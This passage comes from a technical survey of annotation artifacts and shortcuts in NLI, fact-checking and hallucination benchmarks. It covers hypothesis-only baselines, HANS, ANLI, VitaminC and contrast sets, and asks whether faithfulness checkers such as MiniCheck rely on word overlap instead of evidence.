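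Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the baseline on ten datasets. It beat always guessing the most common label on six of them. The largest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses on request, but some datasets built in other ways also contained clues to the label. In one, a program had replaced single words to create non-entailments, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations", whose broken grammar alone suggests the label. In another, a typical hypothesis was "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and the baseline scored 86.6 percent, above the best published result for systems that were also given the premise (80.6). Here general knowledge may have helped as much as any quirk of the data, since judges are usually aware of what happens in court.

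A dataset can have a low hypothesis-only score and still contain artifacts, because some clues involve both texts. In SNLI, 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses consisted entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. A classifier given only the hypothesis can't detect this overlap.

Artifacts are also hard to remove afterwards. Most of the individual labels are correct, and the problem is how the examples are distributed. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, which would be a new artifact. Balancing each word across the labels would work better, but that is hard to do for every word and phrase at once.

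### Fact-checking data and machine-written data

Fact-checking is closer to faithfulness checking than photo captions are, because it compares a claim with evidence from a document. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 claims, by having people alter sentences from Wikipedia. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, without knowing which sentence it came from.

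The easiest way to make a true sentence false is to negate it, and the claims in FEVER reflect this. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) counted how often each two-word phrase occurred with each label. In the training data, 83 percent of claims containing "did not" and 88 percent of those containing "failed to" were labelled as refuted. Given only the claims, the language model BERT reached 61.7 percent accuracy on FEVER, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing among three equally common labels.

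BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so its predictions might have relied on facts from that training. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained an older type of model on the claims alone, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. The model scored 57.3 percent with the learned representations and 54.1 percent with the random ones. The kind of world knowledge in the learned representations therefore explains little of the result, though BERT may have drawn on more.

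They then built a test set on which a checker cannot score well by ignoring the evidence. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair that stated a contrary fact but had the same label. For example, the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and its supporting biography were rewritten so that he was American in both. Matching each claim with the other pair's evidence gives two more pairs, with the opposite label. Every claim therefore appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. A checker that looks only at the claim gives the same verdict both times, so exactly half its answers are right. Its true accept rate equals its false accept rate, and Youden's J is zero, whatever phrases it has learned to recognise.

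Three models trained with evidence scored between 80.8 and 86.2 percent on the ordinary supported and refuted claims, but only 55.9 to 58.7 percent on the newly written pairs. This large drop doesn't mean that the models ignored the evidence. NSMN, then a leading FEVER system, scored highest on the new pairs, and Schuster and colleagues had chosen only originals that it classified correctly. If NSMN had used only the claims, it would have misclassified every original claim paired with new evidence, and at least one of the two pairs for each new claim. It would then have classified at most a third of the new pairs correctly, well below the 58.7 percent it achieved.

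The test changes more than the telltale phrases. Much of the new evidence also contradicts what a model may have learned elsewhere, as in the biography that describes Tim Roth as American. When Schuster and colleagues reweighted the training data so that the phrases no longer predicted the label, accuracy on the new pairs rose by only about three points. Either the reweighting missed subtler clues in the claims, or prior knowledge and unfamiliar wording account for much of the drop.

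Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 96 percent on GPT-4's, 91 percent on Llama's and 86 percent on Mistral's, compared with 72 percent on those written by people. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. Even a classifier trained on the human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88 percent) than on new human ones.

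These models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak used their output without filtering it. More careful prompting might produce more variety. The result still matters for checkers such as MiniCheck that train on synthetic examples. If a language model is told to invent unsupported claims, the kinds of invention it produces most often could become a clue to the label. MiniCheck's builders used a different and more elaborate procedure, so the SNLI figures are not direct evidence about their data. Anyone can check a synthetic training set for this problem by training a classifier on the claims alone and seeing how well it predicts the labels.

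### Clues in the source

The input also includes a source. To teach a model to recognize when a source is insufficient, dataset builders need examples, which they can produce in several ways. For the claim that the Harwick council will pay for the roof out of this year's budget, they could supply an empty field, a notice about bus timetables or the library notice. None of these supports the claim, but only the library notice requires a model to read closely to find that out.

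Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, measured what models learn from each kind of example. Their protocol, NEI-CAP (NEI for "not enough information"), records how each insufficient source came about. They worked mainly with SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts, and trained the same model, DeBERTa, several times, changing only the sources for the NEI examples. Some sources were a fixed placeholder marking the absence of evidence, others were unrelated passages, and others were sentences from predictable positions in a document. Two harder kinds were near-misses from a keyword search, which share many words with the claim, and passages that don't settle the claim, taken from papers cited for it.

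The model trained on placeholders scored a perfect 1.000 on placeholder tests, measured by F1 (which combines missed cases and false alarms), and 0.000 on both harder kinds. Some of the hard examples could have been mislabelled, so two people reviewed 250 candidates and agreed on 223 as truly insufficient. After the removal of easy cases and of claims that overlapped with training data, 54 remained for testing. On these, the right answer is always "not enough information":

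| Insufficient sources used in training | Correctly recognised | Wrongly judged to support the claim | Wrongly judged to refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses from a keyword search | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Other passages from cited papers | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Unrelated passages | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
| Placeholder | 0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Sentences from predictable positions | 0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |

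The placeholder-trained model recognised none of the 54 cases and accepted 87 percent of the claims as supported. It was not close to choosing "not enough information", which it gave an average probability of 1.3 percent. The scores of two other models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, also fell from 1.000 to 0.000 on the hard tests in all five training runs.

Qiu and colleagues present training on placeholders alone as an extreme case, and nobody would deliberately train a product that way. The result for unrelated passages is more worrying in practice, because pairing a claim with a random document is a simple and natural way to create unsupported examples. A model can learn from such pairs to detect a change of topic, and then accept most claims whose source is on the right topic but lacks the necessary fact. Mixing the three easy kinds didn't help, and the model recognised only 17.8 percent of the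 hard cases. Training on a mixture of all five kinds raised this to 91.5 percent.

The placeholder-trained model may not have learned what the table suggests. It recognised 89.8 percent of a different set of 114 insufficient passages, taken from the same documents as the real evidence. Those passages averaged about 24 tokens, against 217 for the keyword and cited-paper examples, so the model may have learned to treat short sources as insufficient. The versions of RoBERTa and SciBERT trained on sentences from predictable positions fit this explanation well. They labelled all 114 passages insufficient, but gave the right verdict on fewer than 1 percent of the passages that did settle the same claims. However, SciBERT trained on placeholders recognised none of the short insufficient passages, so length can't be the whole explanation.

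Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, an instruction-tuned language model that can judge a claim from a prompt without special training. It recognised 96.3 percent of the 54 hard cases, partly because it tended to overuse the answer "not enough information". It gave that answer for 45.3 percent of examples in the main tests, when the correct share was 34.5 percent. After fine-tuning on data with placeholders, it recognised only 1.1 percent of the hard cases. It recognised 90.0 percent after fine-tuning on the two hard kinds and 85.6 percent after fine-tuning on all five kinds, and in both cases it also became much better at identifying refuted claims. Prompted language models may therefore avoid artifacts that mislead smaller trained checkers, but fine-tuning on the wrong examples can remove that advantage. The evidence comes from one model on one scientific dataset, and 54 cases are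 enough to show the drop to 1.1 percent but too few to rank the better methods.

### Misleading scores on hallucination benchmarks

Some systems sold or published as hallucination detectors don't compare a claim with a source. They look for signs that an answer is wrong in the internal states of the model that wrote it, or in the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Two recent studies of artifacts in hallucination benchmarks mainly concern these detectors, so the scores they report are weak evidence about checkers like MiniCheck. But both kinds of system are often tested on the same benchmarks, and the artifacts could affect results for either.

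One of the benchmarks is *RAGTruth* (2024), a corpus of answers that language models wrote from supplied material, in which human annotators marked the hallucinated words. The tasks were question answering, summarising, and turning structured data into text. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, noticed that these tasks had very different error rates. Annotators found hallucinations in 86 percent of Llama 2 7B's data-to-text outputs, 52 percent of its answers to questions and 46 percent of its summaries.

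Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that ignores the answer and predicts a hallucination whenever the task is data-to-text. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5. ReDeEP, then the leading detector, scored 0.73 or 0.75 depending on the version. ReDeEP uses the model's attention to the supplied text and changes inside the model's layers. When they tested the 0.73 version on each task separately, it scored 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text, which is worse than guessing. Much of its overall score came from distinguishing the tasks. The tasks are easy to distinguish because data-to-text prompts contain data in a distinctive format, and a simple classifier could identify the task perfectly from the model's internal states.

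The error arises when someone pools the tasks into one score. Dubanowska and colleagues don't blame the dataset, whose builders had reported results for each task. A checker that reads the source could use the same clue if it trained on the pooled data, because the distinctive format is in the source too. Reporting each task separately would expose this.

The second study, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), found that in four of its six datasets, including HaluEval, the prompt contained both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. A baseline that measured only the word similarity between the two answers scored 0.98 on HaluEval. The study compared 22 detection methods on the six datasets, none of which checks an answer against a source document. Most of the methods use internal states, while a few use output probabilities or compare several answers from the same model.

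That baseline needs the reference answer, so its score shows how strongly the wording of the answers is tied to the label, not how well a detector could do without the leak. A rerun of the researchers' own method, DRIFT, is more informative. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the answers in the prompt and 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. Freely written errors may also be subtler than planted ones, so the leak may not account for the whole drop. Many of the other methods scored close to 0.5 on HaluEval even when given the answers, which shows that a detector doesn't necessarily use the leak.

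Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that all the methods perform near chance on RAGTruth, where no answer leaks, with scores between 0.43 and 0.57. But their results table includes one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39, so "most" would be safer than "all".

### Does a particular checker use the shortcut?

A claim-only baseline is a separate model trained without the source. Its success shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a checker trained on the same data with both texts might have learned the shortcut, the intended task or a mixture. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a RoBERTa model scored 61.5 percent on FEVER from claims alone and 88.9 percent with the evidence. The extra 27 points must come from the evidence, but the comparison doesn't show how the full model reached the verdicts it could have guessed from the claim alone.

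Gururangan and colleagues thought that NLI models relied heavily on artifacts. They split the SNLI test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. DIIN, the best of three models that saw both texts, scored 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second. The gap is consistent with reliance on artifacts, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons. A model that had learned only what the classifier learned would have scored zero on the second group.

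Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They selected examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain clues. They then kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a caption that put the girl in a green field, so they moved the caption's scene to the Sahara. A model that relies on clues in the hypothesis will keep its old answer.

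A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data gave the new correct label for about 73 percent of the 300 edited SNLI examples, compared with 91 percent on the normal test set. The model was clearly using the premise, but its accuracy varied by type of change. It was 90 percent when a contradiction became an entailment but only 42 percent when a neutral example did. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details, and the model often failed to label such a sentence as entailed even after the premise had been changed to support it. A checker with the same bias would reject supported claims because they sounded like embellishments. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only baseline shows only that a model *might* be ignoring the premise.

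Deleting the source and seeing whether the checker still accepts the claim is much quicker than editing premises by hand. But Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, object that this gives the checker an input unlike anything it trained on. If the verdict stays the same, the checker may have been ignoring the source, or it may be responding unpredictably to a strange input. If the checker rejects the claim, that isn't much evidence that it reads sources carefully either. The placeholder-trained DeBERTa would do very well on a source-removal test because it had learned to recognise missing evidence, yet it accepted 87 percent of the claims in the hard cases.

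Elazar and colleagues replace the source instead. Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test takes the examples on which a model predicts a definite relation between two texts, and swaps one text for its counterpart from a randomly chosen example. The new pair is almost always unrelated. They checked this by hand on 50 examples from each of ten datasets and found that the correct answer should change in 92 to 100 percent of cases. For a faithfulness checker, the measure would be

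attentiveness = (accepted claims that the checker rejects after the swap) / (all claims it accepted before the swap).

The test needs no access to the checker's internals and no new labels. Elazar and colleagues found that models didn't always rely on clues that a partial-input baseline could exploit, and that how much they did varied mainly with the dataset. Accuracy didn't reliably indicate attentiveness. As GPT-3 received more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose but its attentiveness fell. Adding swapped examples to the training data often improved attentiveness.

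*Decodable but Not Faithful* reports a more recent experiment on FEVER that also separates accuracy from sensitivity to evidence, with mixed results. The experiment kept each claim but swapped its evidence, and compared classifiers that could see the claim with classifiers that saw only the evidence.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) tested classifiers on a pretrained model and on a model trained from scratch. With the pretrained model, the classifier that saw the claim was about 84 percent accurate but tended to keep its original answer when the evidence was swapped. The evidence-only classifier was 44 percent accurate and followed the new evidence in about 46 percent of cases. With the model trained from scratch, the classifier that saw the claim was 99.0 percent accurate and followed the new evidence 97.2 percent of the time. Both classifiers that saw the claim could have used clues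 in it, but they behaved quite differently, so each checker needs its own test.

But random swaps are easy to detect. If a tester replaces the Harwick notice with one about a swimming pool, even a checker that only counts shared words will reject the closure claim and pass the test. The same checker would probably fail if the tester kept the notice but changed the date to 10 June, or removed only the sentence about the closure.

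Qiu and colleagues ran this harder kind of swap by pairing each of 114 claims with a passage that settled it and then with a related passage that didn't. They counted a success only if the model got both right. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 53.5 percent of the pairs before fine-tuning, 12.6 percent after fine-tuning with placeholders, and about 65 percent after fine-tuning with either of the better mixtures. The paired passages could still differ in length and style, so the model may have gotten some pairs right without judging whether the evidence was sufficient. Editing a single fact in the source leaves fewer such differences but takes more work for each example.

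## Adversarial test sets and whether their lessons carry over to checkers

An adversarial test set contains examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that relies on the shortcut will fail them, however well it does on ordinary data. Researchers have built these sets by writing sentences that break a particular rule, paying people to fool a current model, and changing single facts in a source. The best-known results concern NLI and fact-checking models from 2019 to 2021, so applying them to the checkers now in use requires further argument.

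### Sentences that break a rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models judge entailment by three crude rules. A model using the lexical overlap rule accepts any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. With the subsequence rule, it accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, and with the constituent rule, any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. To detect these rules, the researchers generated a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from 30 sentence templates. It has 10,000 sentence pairs for each rule, and the rule gives the right answer for only half of them.

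BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 84 percent on the ordinary MultiNLI test set. On HANS, where guessing would score 50 percent, its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the rule happened to work:

| Rule | Pair that breaks the rule | Accuracy where the rule works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
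| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

In the lexical overlap group, BERT accepted 95 percent of the entailed hypotheses and 84 percent of those that were not entailed, for a Youden's J of only 0.11. J was 0.03 for the subsequence group and 0.14 for the constituent group. The sentences are odd, and crowd workers judged only 76 percent of a sample correctly, but they were equally accurate whether or not the hypothesis followed. Three linguists averaged 97 percent.

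Some of the templates resemble real errors in summaries. "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does not entail that the lawyer saw the banker, but BERT rejected the inference only 22 percent of the time. When the premise began with a word such as "probably" and the hypothesis left it out, BERT was right 8 percent of the time. A checker with the same weakness would pass summaries that state a reported claim or a guess as fact.

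McCoy and colleagues trace the failure largely to the training data. MultiNLI has 2,158 training pairs in which the lexical overlap rule gives the right answer and only 261 in which it doesn't, so training does little to correct a model that relies on the rule. But these pairs make up less than 1 percent of MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples, so the strict rule can't account for most of BERT's 84 percent accuracy. A looser preference for shared words might account for more, but HANS doesn't measure that.

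### People against the current model

HANS tests only the rules its builders thought of. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers search for weaknesses instead. Each worker received a short passage and a label, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the current model would misclassify. After every attempt, the worker saw the model's probabilities and could try again. Other people then checked the successful examples. At the end of each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data, and workers tried to fool that model in the next round.

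The first round targeted BERT, and the next two targeted groups of RoBERTa models. The result, ANLI, has about 163,000 training examples and 3,200 test examples. The test examples all fooled the model of their round. These are the accuracies of several models on the three test sets, where guessing would score 33 percent:

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
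| BERT: SNLI and MultiNLI | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa: SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa: hypotheses only, from SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| RoBERTa: hypotheses only, from all four datasets | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

The clues that predict labels in SNLI and MultiNLI don't help on ANLI, since a model that learned only those clues did no better than guessing. But ANLI has its own clues, since a model that saw only hypotheses, with ANLI's included in its training data, scored well above chance. In the last two rounds, the full model beat it by less than three points. Nie and colleagues conclude that the examples were too hard for the models of the time, because training on ANLI alone gave good results on MultiNLI. This accounts better for the full model's low score than for the hypothesis-only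 model's high score.

ANLI's labels are also an imperfect fit for faithfulness. In samples of 500 examples from each round, an average of 58 percent required further reasoning or outside facts. In one of these examples, a crowd at a rugby match chants the name of a goose that has run onto the field, and the annotators agreed this entails that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The inference is reasonable, but a careful checker might require more support from the source.

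### One fact changed in the source

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) describes VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia edits that change a fact in a sentence but leave the rest the same. One edit raised the Prius family's worldwide sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports the claim that Prius sold fewer than 5 million units, while the new one refutes it.

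To build VitaminC, annotators reviewed about 305,000 edited sentences and found 107,000 factual changes. For each change, they wrote two claims where possible, one supported only by the old sentence and one only by the new. They avoided copying exact figures so that shared words would not reveal the label. With additional pairs based on FEVER, the dataset has about 489,000 claim-evidence pairs.

ALBERT, a small language model, scored 95.1 percent on FEVER after training on it, but only 54.8 percent on VitaminC's real edits. When the evidence for a FEVER claim changed so that the right verdict changed, the model switched its verdict in 56 percent of cases, so it was using the evidence some of the time. After training on both datasets, it switched in 86 percent of cases and still scored 94.2 percent on FEVER. More data alone doesn't explain the gain, because when training sets were fixed at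 100,000 examples, a larger share from VitaminC gave better results on other adversarial tests.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends a similar procedure for language datasets in general. Experts make small edits to a test example, most of which change the correct answer. The edited examples form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. For the Harwick closure claim, the contrast set might include a notice with the date changed to 10 June and one in which the library stays open throughout the repairs. A checker that accepted the claim for both notices would fail.

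The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets, and leading models performed up to 25 percent worse on them. They kept models out of the writing process, unlike in ANLI, because people who see a model's answers as they write gradually focus on that model's particular weaknesses.

### How newer models do

Recent results suggest that fine-tuned NLI models still have some of these weaknesses. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies whether a system can judge entailment from generated pictures of the premise, but it also tests models on text. It uses samples of the SNLI examples that Gururangan and colleagues classed as easy or hard, depending on whether a classifier that saw only the hypothesis could guess the label. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored 98.9 percent on the easy sample and 83.1 percent on the hard one. GPT-4o, a general language model,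 scored 96.3 and 85.6 percent. Each sample has fewer than 300 examples, so the difference between the models on the hard one means little, and GPT-4o may have seen SNLI during training.

To separate guessing from ordinary difficulty, Ignatev and colleagues also replaced every premise with "Something is happening." RoBERTa still chose the original label for 51.4 percent of the easy hypotheses, compared with 28.1 percent of the hard ones, so it must have been guessing some of these labels from the hypothesis alone.

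Another test used 200 pairs written in the style of HANS, such as the premise "The girl who greets the dog laughs" with the hypothesis "The dog laughs". RoBERTa scored 65.5 percent, against 50 for guessing. GPT-4o scored 85 percent when it judged hypotheses against pictures of the premises, and faulty pictures caused 25 of its 30 errors. This result is little direct evidence of how well GPT-4o reads text. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are much stronger, so sentences this simple probably give them little trouble. Small fine-tuned models are the greater concern, and many checkers still use them because they are cheap to run.

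### What passing an adversarial set proves

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model's judgments are wrong near a given example, but passing shows only that the model doesn't use the rules the set was built to expose, at least on examples of that kind.

Follow-up experiments on HANS show the limits of passing an adversarial test. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MultiNLI training data, and BERT's score rose to 100 percent in every group. They then retrained it without some of the templates and tested it on those. One missing template had entailed pairs like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". BERT accepted all of these pairs before the extra training and rejected all of them after it. The remaining examples included many passive premises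 whose hypotheses didn't follow, so BERT had probably learned to reject whenever the premise was passive. In a checker, the same change would replace one kind of false acceptance with false rejections of supported claims.

Some of the improvement carried over to other material. On a separate set of comparisons, where both sentences again used the same words, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones.

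Success on one adversarial set may not transfer to another. Schuster and colleagues took a model that scored 93.4 F1 on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with nearly identical words, and used it to find Wikipedia edits that change a fact. It scored 60.5 on that task, slightly below a baseline that simply counted how much the text had changed. Training ALBERT on both FEVER and VitaminC raised its accuracy on ANLI only from 32.9 to 38.5 percent, which is close to guessing.

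Results on ANLI also depend on which model the workers attacked. BERT scored zero on the first round by design, while RoBERTa, with the same training data, scored 47.6 percent. In the later rounds, workers attacked RoBERTa, and BERT outscored it despite being weaker on ordinary tests. A checker could therefore do well on ANLI partly because its weaknesses differ from those of RoBERTa in 2019.

### From NLI models to checkers

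The case against trusting checkers on the strength of this history runs as follows:

1. NLI models reached high scores through shortcuts.
2. Checkers inherit NLI data, or data that people built in a similar way.
3. The benchmarks that validate checkers do not break those shortcuts.
4. So a checker's agreement with human labels does not show that its verdicts track support.

The claim about NLI models is partly right, but the evidence shows only that they rely partly on shortcuts. HANS and the hypothesis-only results show that shortcuts were available and that models used some of them. But RoBERTa also responded correctly to most of Srikanth and Rudinger's edits to the premise, and ALBERT changed its verdict more than half the time when the evidence was altered.

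Whether checkers inherit the problem depends on their training data, which differs a good deal:

| Checker | Training data |
|---|---|
| SummaC | Scores from an existing NLI model; the second version adds a small layer trained on 10,000 synthetic examples |
| The NLI model in the TRUE comparison | ANLI |
| AlignScore | Datasets from seven tasks, including NLI, fact verification, paraphrase and summarisation |
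| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 21,000 ANLI examples and 14,000 synthetic ones |
| MiniCheck 7B | 21,000 ANLI examples and 14,000 synthetic ones, built on a general chat model |

SummaC inherits whatever shortcuts its NLI model has. The small layer in its second version receives only a distribution of entailment scores, so it can't learn to react to particular words, but it also can't change how the NLI model interprets the text. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes AlignScore's mixture of training tasks, whose effect is harder to judge. The seven tasks are unlikely to share all the same artifacts, but training on paraphrase and text similarity may well encourage reliance on shared words.

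ANLI is the main NLI source for the other three. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) identifies an 11-billion-parameter model trained on it as the best NLI model previously reported on the TRUE benchmark. The figures for MiniCheck 7B come from its developer's model card, Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*. (Seo and colleagues give the two numbers the other way round.)

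ANLI was collected to defeat shortcuts, so training on it should help somewhat, particularly for the original MiniCheck, whose builders used only examples that had fooled the attacked models. But ANLI doesn't remove every shortcut. Nie and colleagues tested RoBERTa on "stress tests", which systematically alter ordinary NLI examples. Adding ANLI to the training data raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 percent. Another test appends "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers word overlap without changing the answer. Accuracy there barely changed, going from 67.9 to 67.4 percent, so ANLI apparently did nothing about the model's sensitivity to overlap.

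MiniCheck's synthetic examples make it harder for a model to succeed by looking only at the claim. One of the two procedures in *MiniCheck* splits a claim into facts and has GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that establish it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes one document with all the sentences and others that each leave one out. The same claim therefore appears with sources that support it and sources that don't, as in a contrast set. The second procedure starts from human-written documents and removes one sentence at a time. The 14,000 examples contain only about 3,400 distinct claims, so a model that memorised the claims would often be wrong.

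The first procedure may still leave a clue in the claim's length. Each document is paired with combinations of the claim's facts, and a combination is unsupported if it includes the fact that the document no longer establishes. If the claim has n facts, a fraction k/n of the combinations with k facts are unsupported. With four facts, that is a quarter of the single facts, half of the pairs, and always the whole claim. A model could therefore learn to label longer claims as unsupported. Longer claims in real answers also have more room for error, so the pattern isn't purely artificial, and MiniCheck's final selection of examples may have evened it out. A baseline that sees only the claim would show whether it did.

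A more serious objection is that general language models don't learn mainly from NLI datasets, so an argument about inherited NLI data doesn't apply to most LLM judges. But general models and trained checkers aren't entirely separate. MiniCheck 7B began as a general chat model, and Qiu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on badly chosen examples could ruin another model's ability to recognise insufficient evidence. Checkers can also be trained on labels from large language models. To build TrueTeacher, a training set for checkers, researchers used a 540-billion-parameter language model, adapted to NLI, to label machine-written summaries. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* reports that checkers trained on this set did better than those trained on ANLI. They would also have been trained on any systematic errors in the large model's labels.

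### Do the benchmarks break the shortcuts?

An inherited shortcut raises a checker's score only if it also predicts the benchmark's labels. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, tested how well clues in the hypothesis carry over between datasets. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.63 on both MultiNLI and SICK, where people labelled ready-made sentence pairs. On JOCI, whose hypotheses came from general world knowledge, it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. A model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46 on JOCI, so the clues it had learned were slightly misleading there. When the researchers reweighted MultiNLI to weaken the clues, a full NLI model's accuracy on JOCI rose from 41 percent to as much as 49 percent.

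Most claims in LLM-AggreFact, the collection of datasets used to test MiniCheck, come from language models doing ordinary tasks, and nobody planted errors in them. They were not written by crowd workers who needed a quick contradiction, so there is little reason to expect words like "nobody" or "sleeping" to predict the label. A checker that had learned to rely on those words would probably lose accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, so good results there are some evidence that a checker doesn't rely on them much.

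Word overlap is different because it also correlates with support in ordinary output, as it did in BEGIN's chatbot replies. LLM-AggreFact leaves its claims unedited, which makes it realistic but preserves this correlation. Seo and colleagues removed near-verbatim claims, but this affects only the most extreme cases of overlap.

TRUE partly contradicts the claim that benchmarks don't include cases where shortcuts fail. Its eleven datasets include PAWS and VitaminC, in the latter of which nearly identical sources can require opposite verdicts. Honovich and colleagues' overlap baseline failed on PAWS while their large NLI model did well, so the NLI model can't have relied on word overlap alone. An average across all the datasets would hide this, because a checker could offset poor results on PAWS with good ones on datasets where overlap predicts the label.

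The conclusion about human labels depends much more on the benchmarks than on the checkers' training data. When supported claims also tend to overlap more with the source, high agreement with human labels doesn't show whether a checker measures support or overlap. Evidence about NLI models and their training data only makes it more plausible that a checker relies on overlap. The conclusion therefore still applies to LLM judges and other checkers that learned from different text, even if they have never seen an NLI dataset.

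Vendors often claim more than their benchmark results justify. Bespoke Labs' product page *Bespoke MiniCheck* equates "grounded factuality" with textual entailment and cites a score of 77.4 percent on LLM-AggreFact. If that is balanced accuracy, the measure in the developer's own evaluation code, it corresponds to a Youden's J of about 0.55. Much of that could come from detecting whether sources support claims, but finding out how much would require scoring a simple overlap measure on the same examples and running tests that change the overlap while leaving support the same.

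## How word overlap, rewording and filler change a checker's score

The most direct way to find out how far a checker relies on overlap is to change the wording of a claim while leaving its support alone, or to change its support while leaving most of the wording alone. A common measure of overlap is ROUGE-2 precision:

ROUGE-2 precision is the fraction of pairs of neighbouring words in the claim that also occur in the source.

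A sentence copied from the source scores 1, and one that shares no two-word sequence with it scores 0.

### An altered copy and a faithful paraphrase

The Harwick notice includes the sentence "The council expects the work to take eight weeks." The table compares a copy of it that has one wrong number with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning:

| Claim | Word pairs found in the notice | ROUGE-2 precision | Overlap rule with threshold 0.5 | Careful reader |
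|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council expects the work to take six weeks | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Accepts | Rejects |
| The council thinks roof repairs will last eight weeks | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Rejects | Accepts |

In the claim with the wrong number, only two word pairs fail to match the source, "take six" and "six weeks". The paraphrase shares only "the council" and "eight weeks" with it. The unsupported claim therefore scores higher, so no threshold can get both claims right. A careful reader finds the sentence about the council's timetable, works out from the sentence before it that "the work" means the roof repairs, and compares six with eight.

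Longer sentences make the problem worse. Changing one word in the middle of a copied n-word sentence usually gives a score of (n − 3)/(n − 1). That is 0.75 for a nine-word sentence but 0.92 for a 25-word one, although the error may be just as serious.

Checkers from around 2020 were bad at telling copied source sentences from altered copies. In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) tested six checkers, including three ordinary NLI models and FactCC, which was trained on artificially damaged news sentences. In one test, they copied sentences from the source and replaced a verb or adjective with its opposite, so that guests waited for a show to "end" instead of "commence". An NLI model based on RoBERTa accepted 93 percent of the unaltered copies and 88 percent of the altered ones. Youden's J on this test works out at between 0.02 and 0.09 for all six checkers. Some automatic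 replacements don't make a sentence false, but a manual check of a sample found that more than 90 percent of the labels were right, so bad labels can't explain scores this low.

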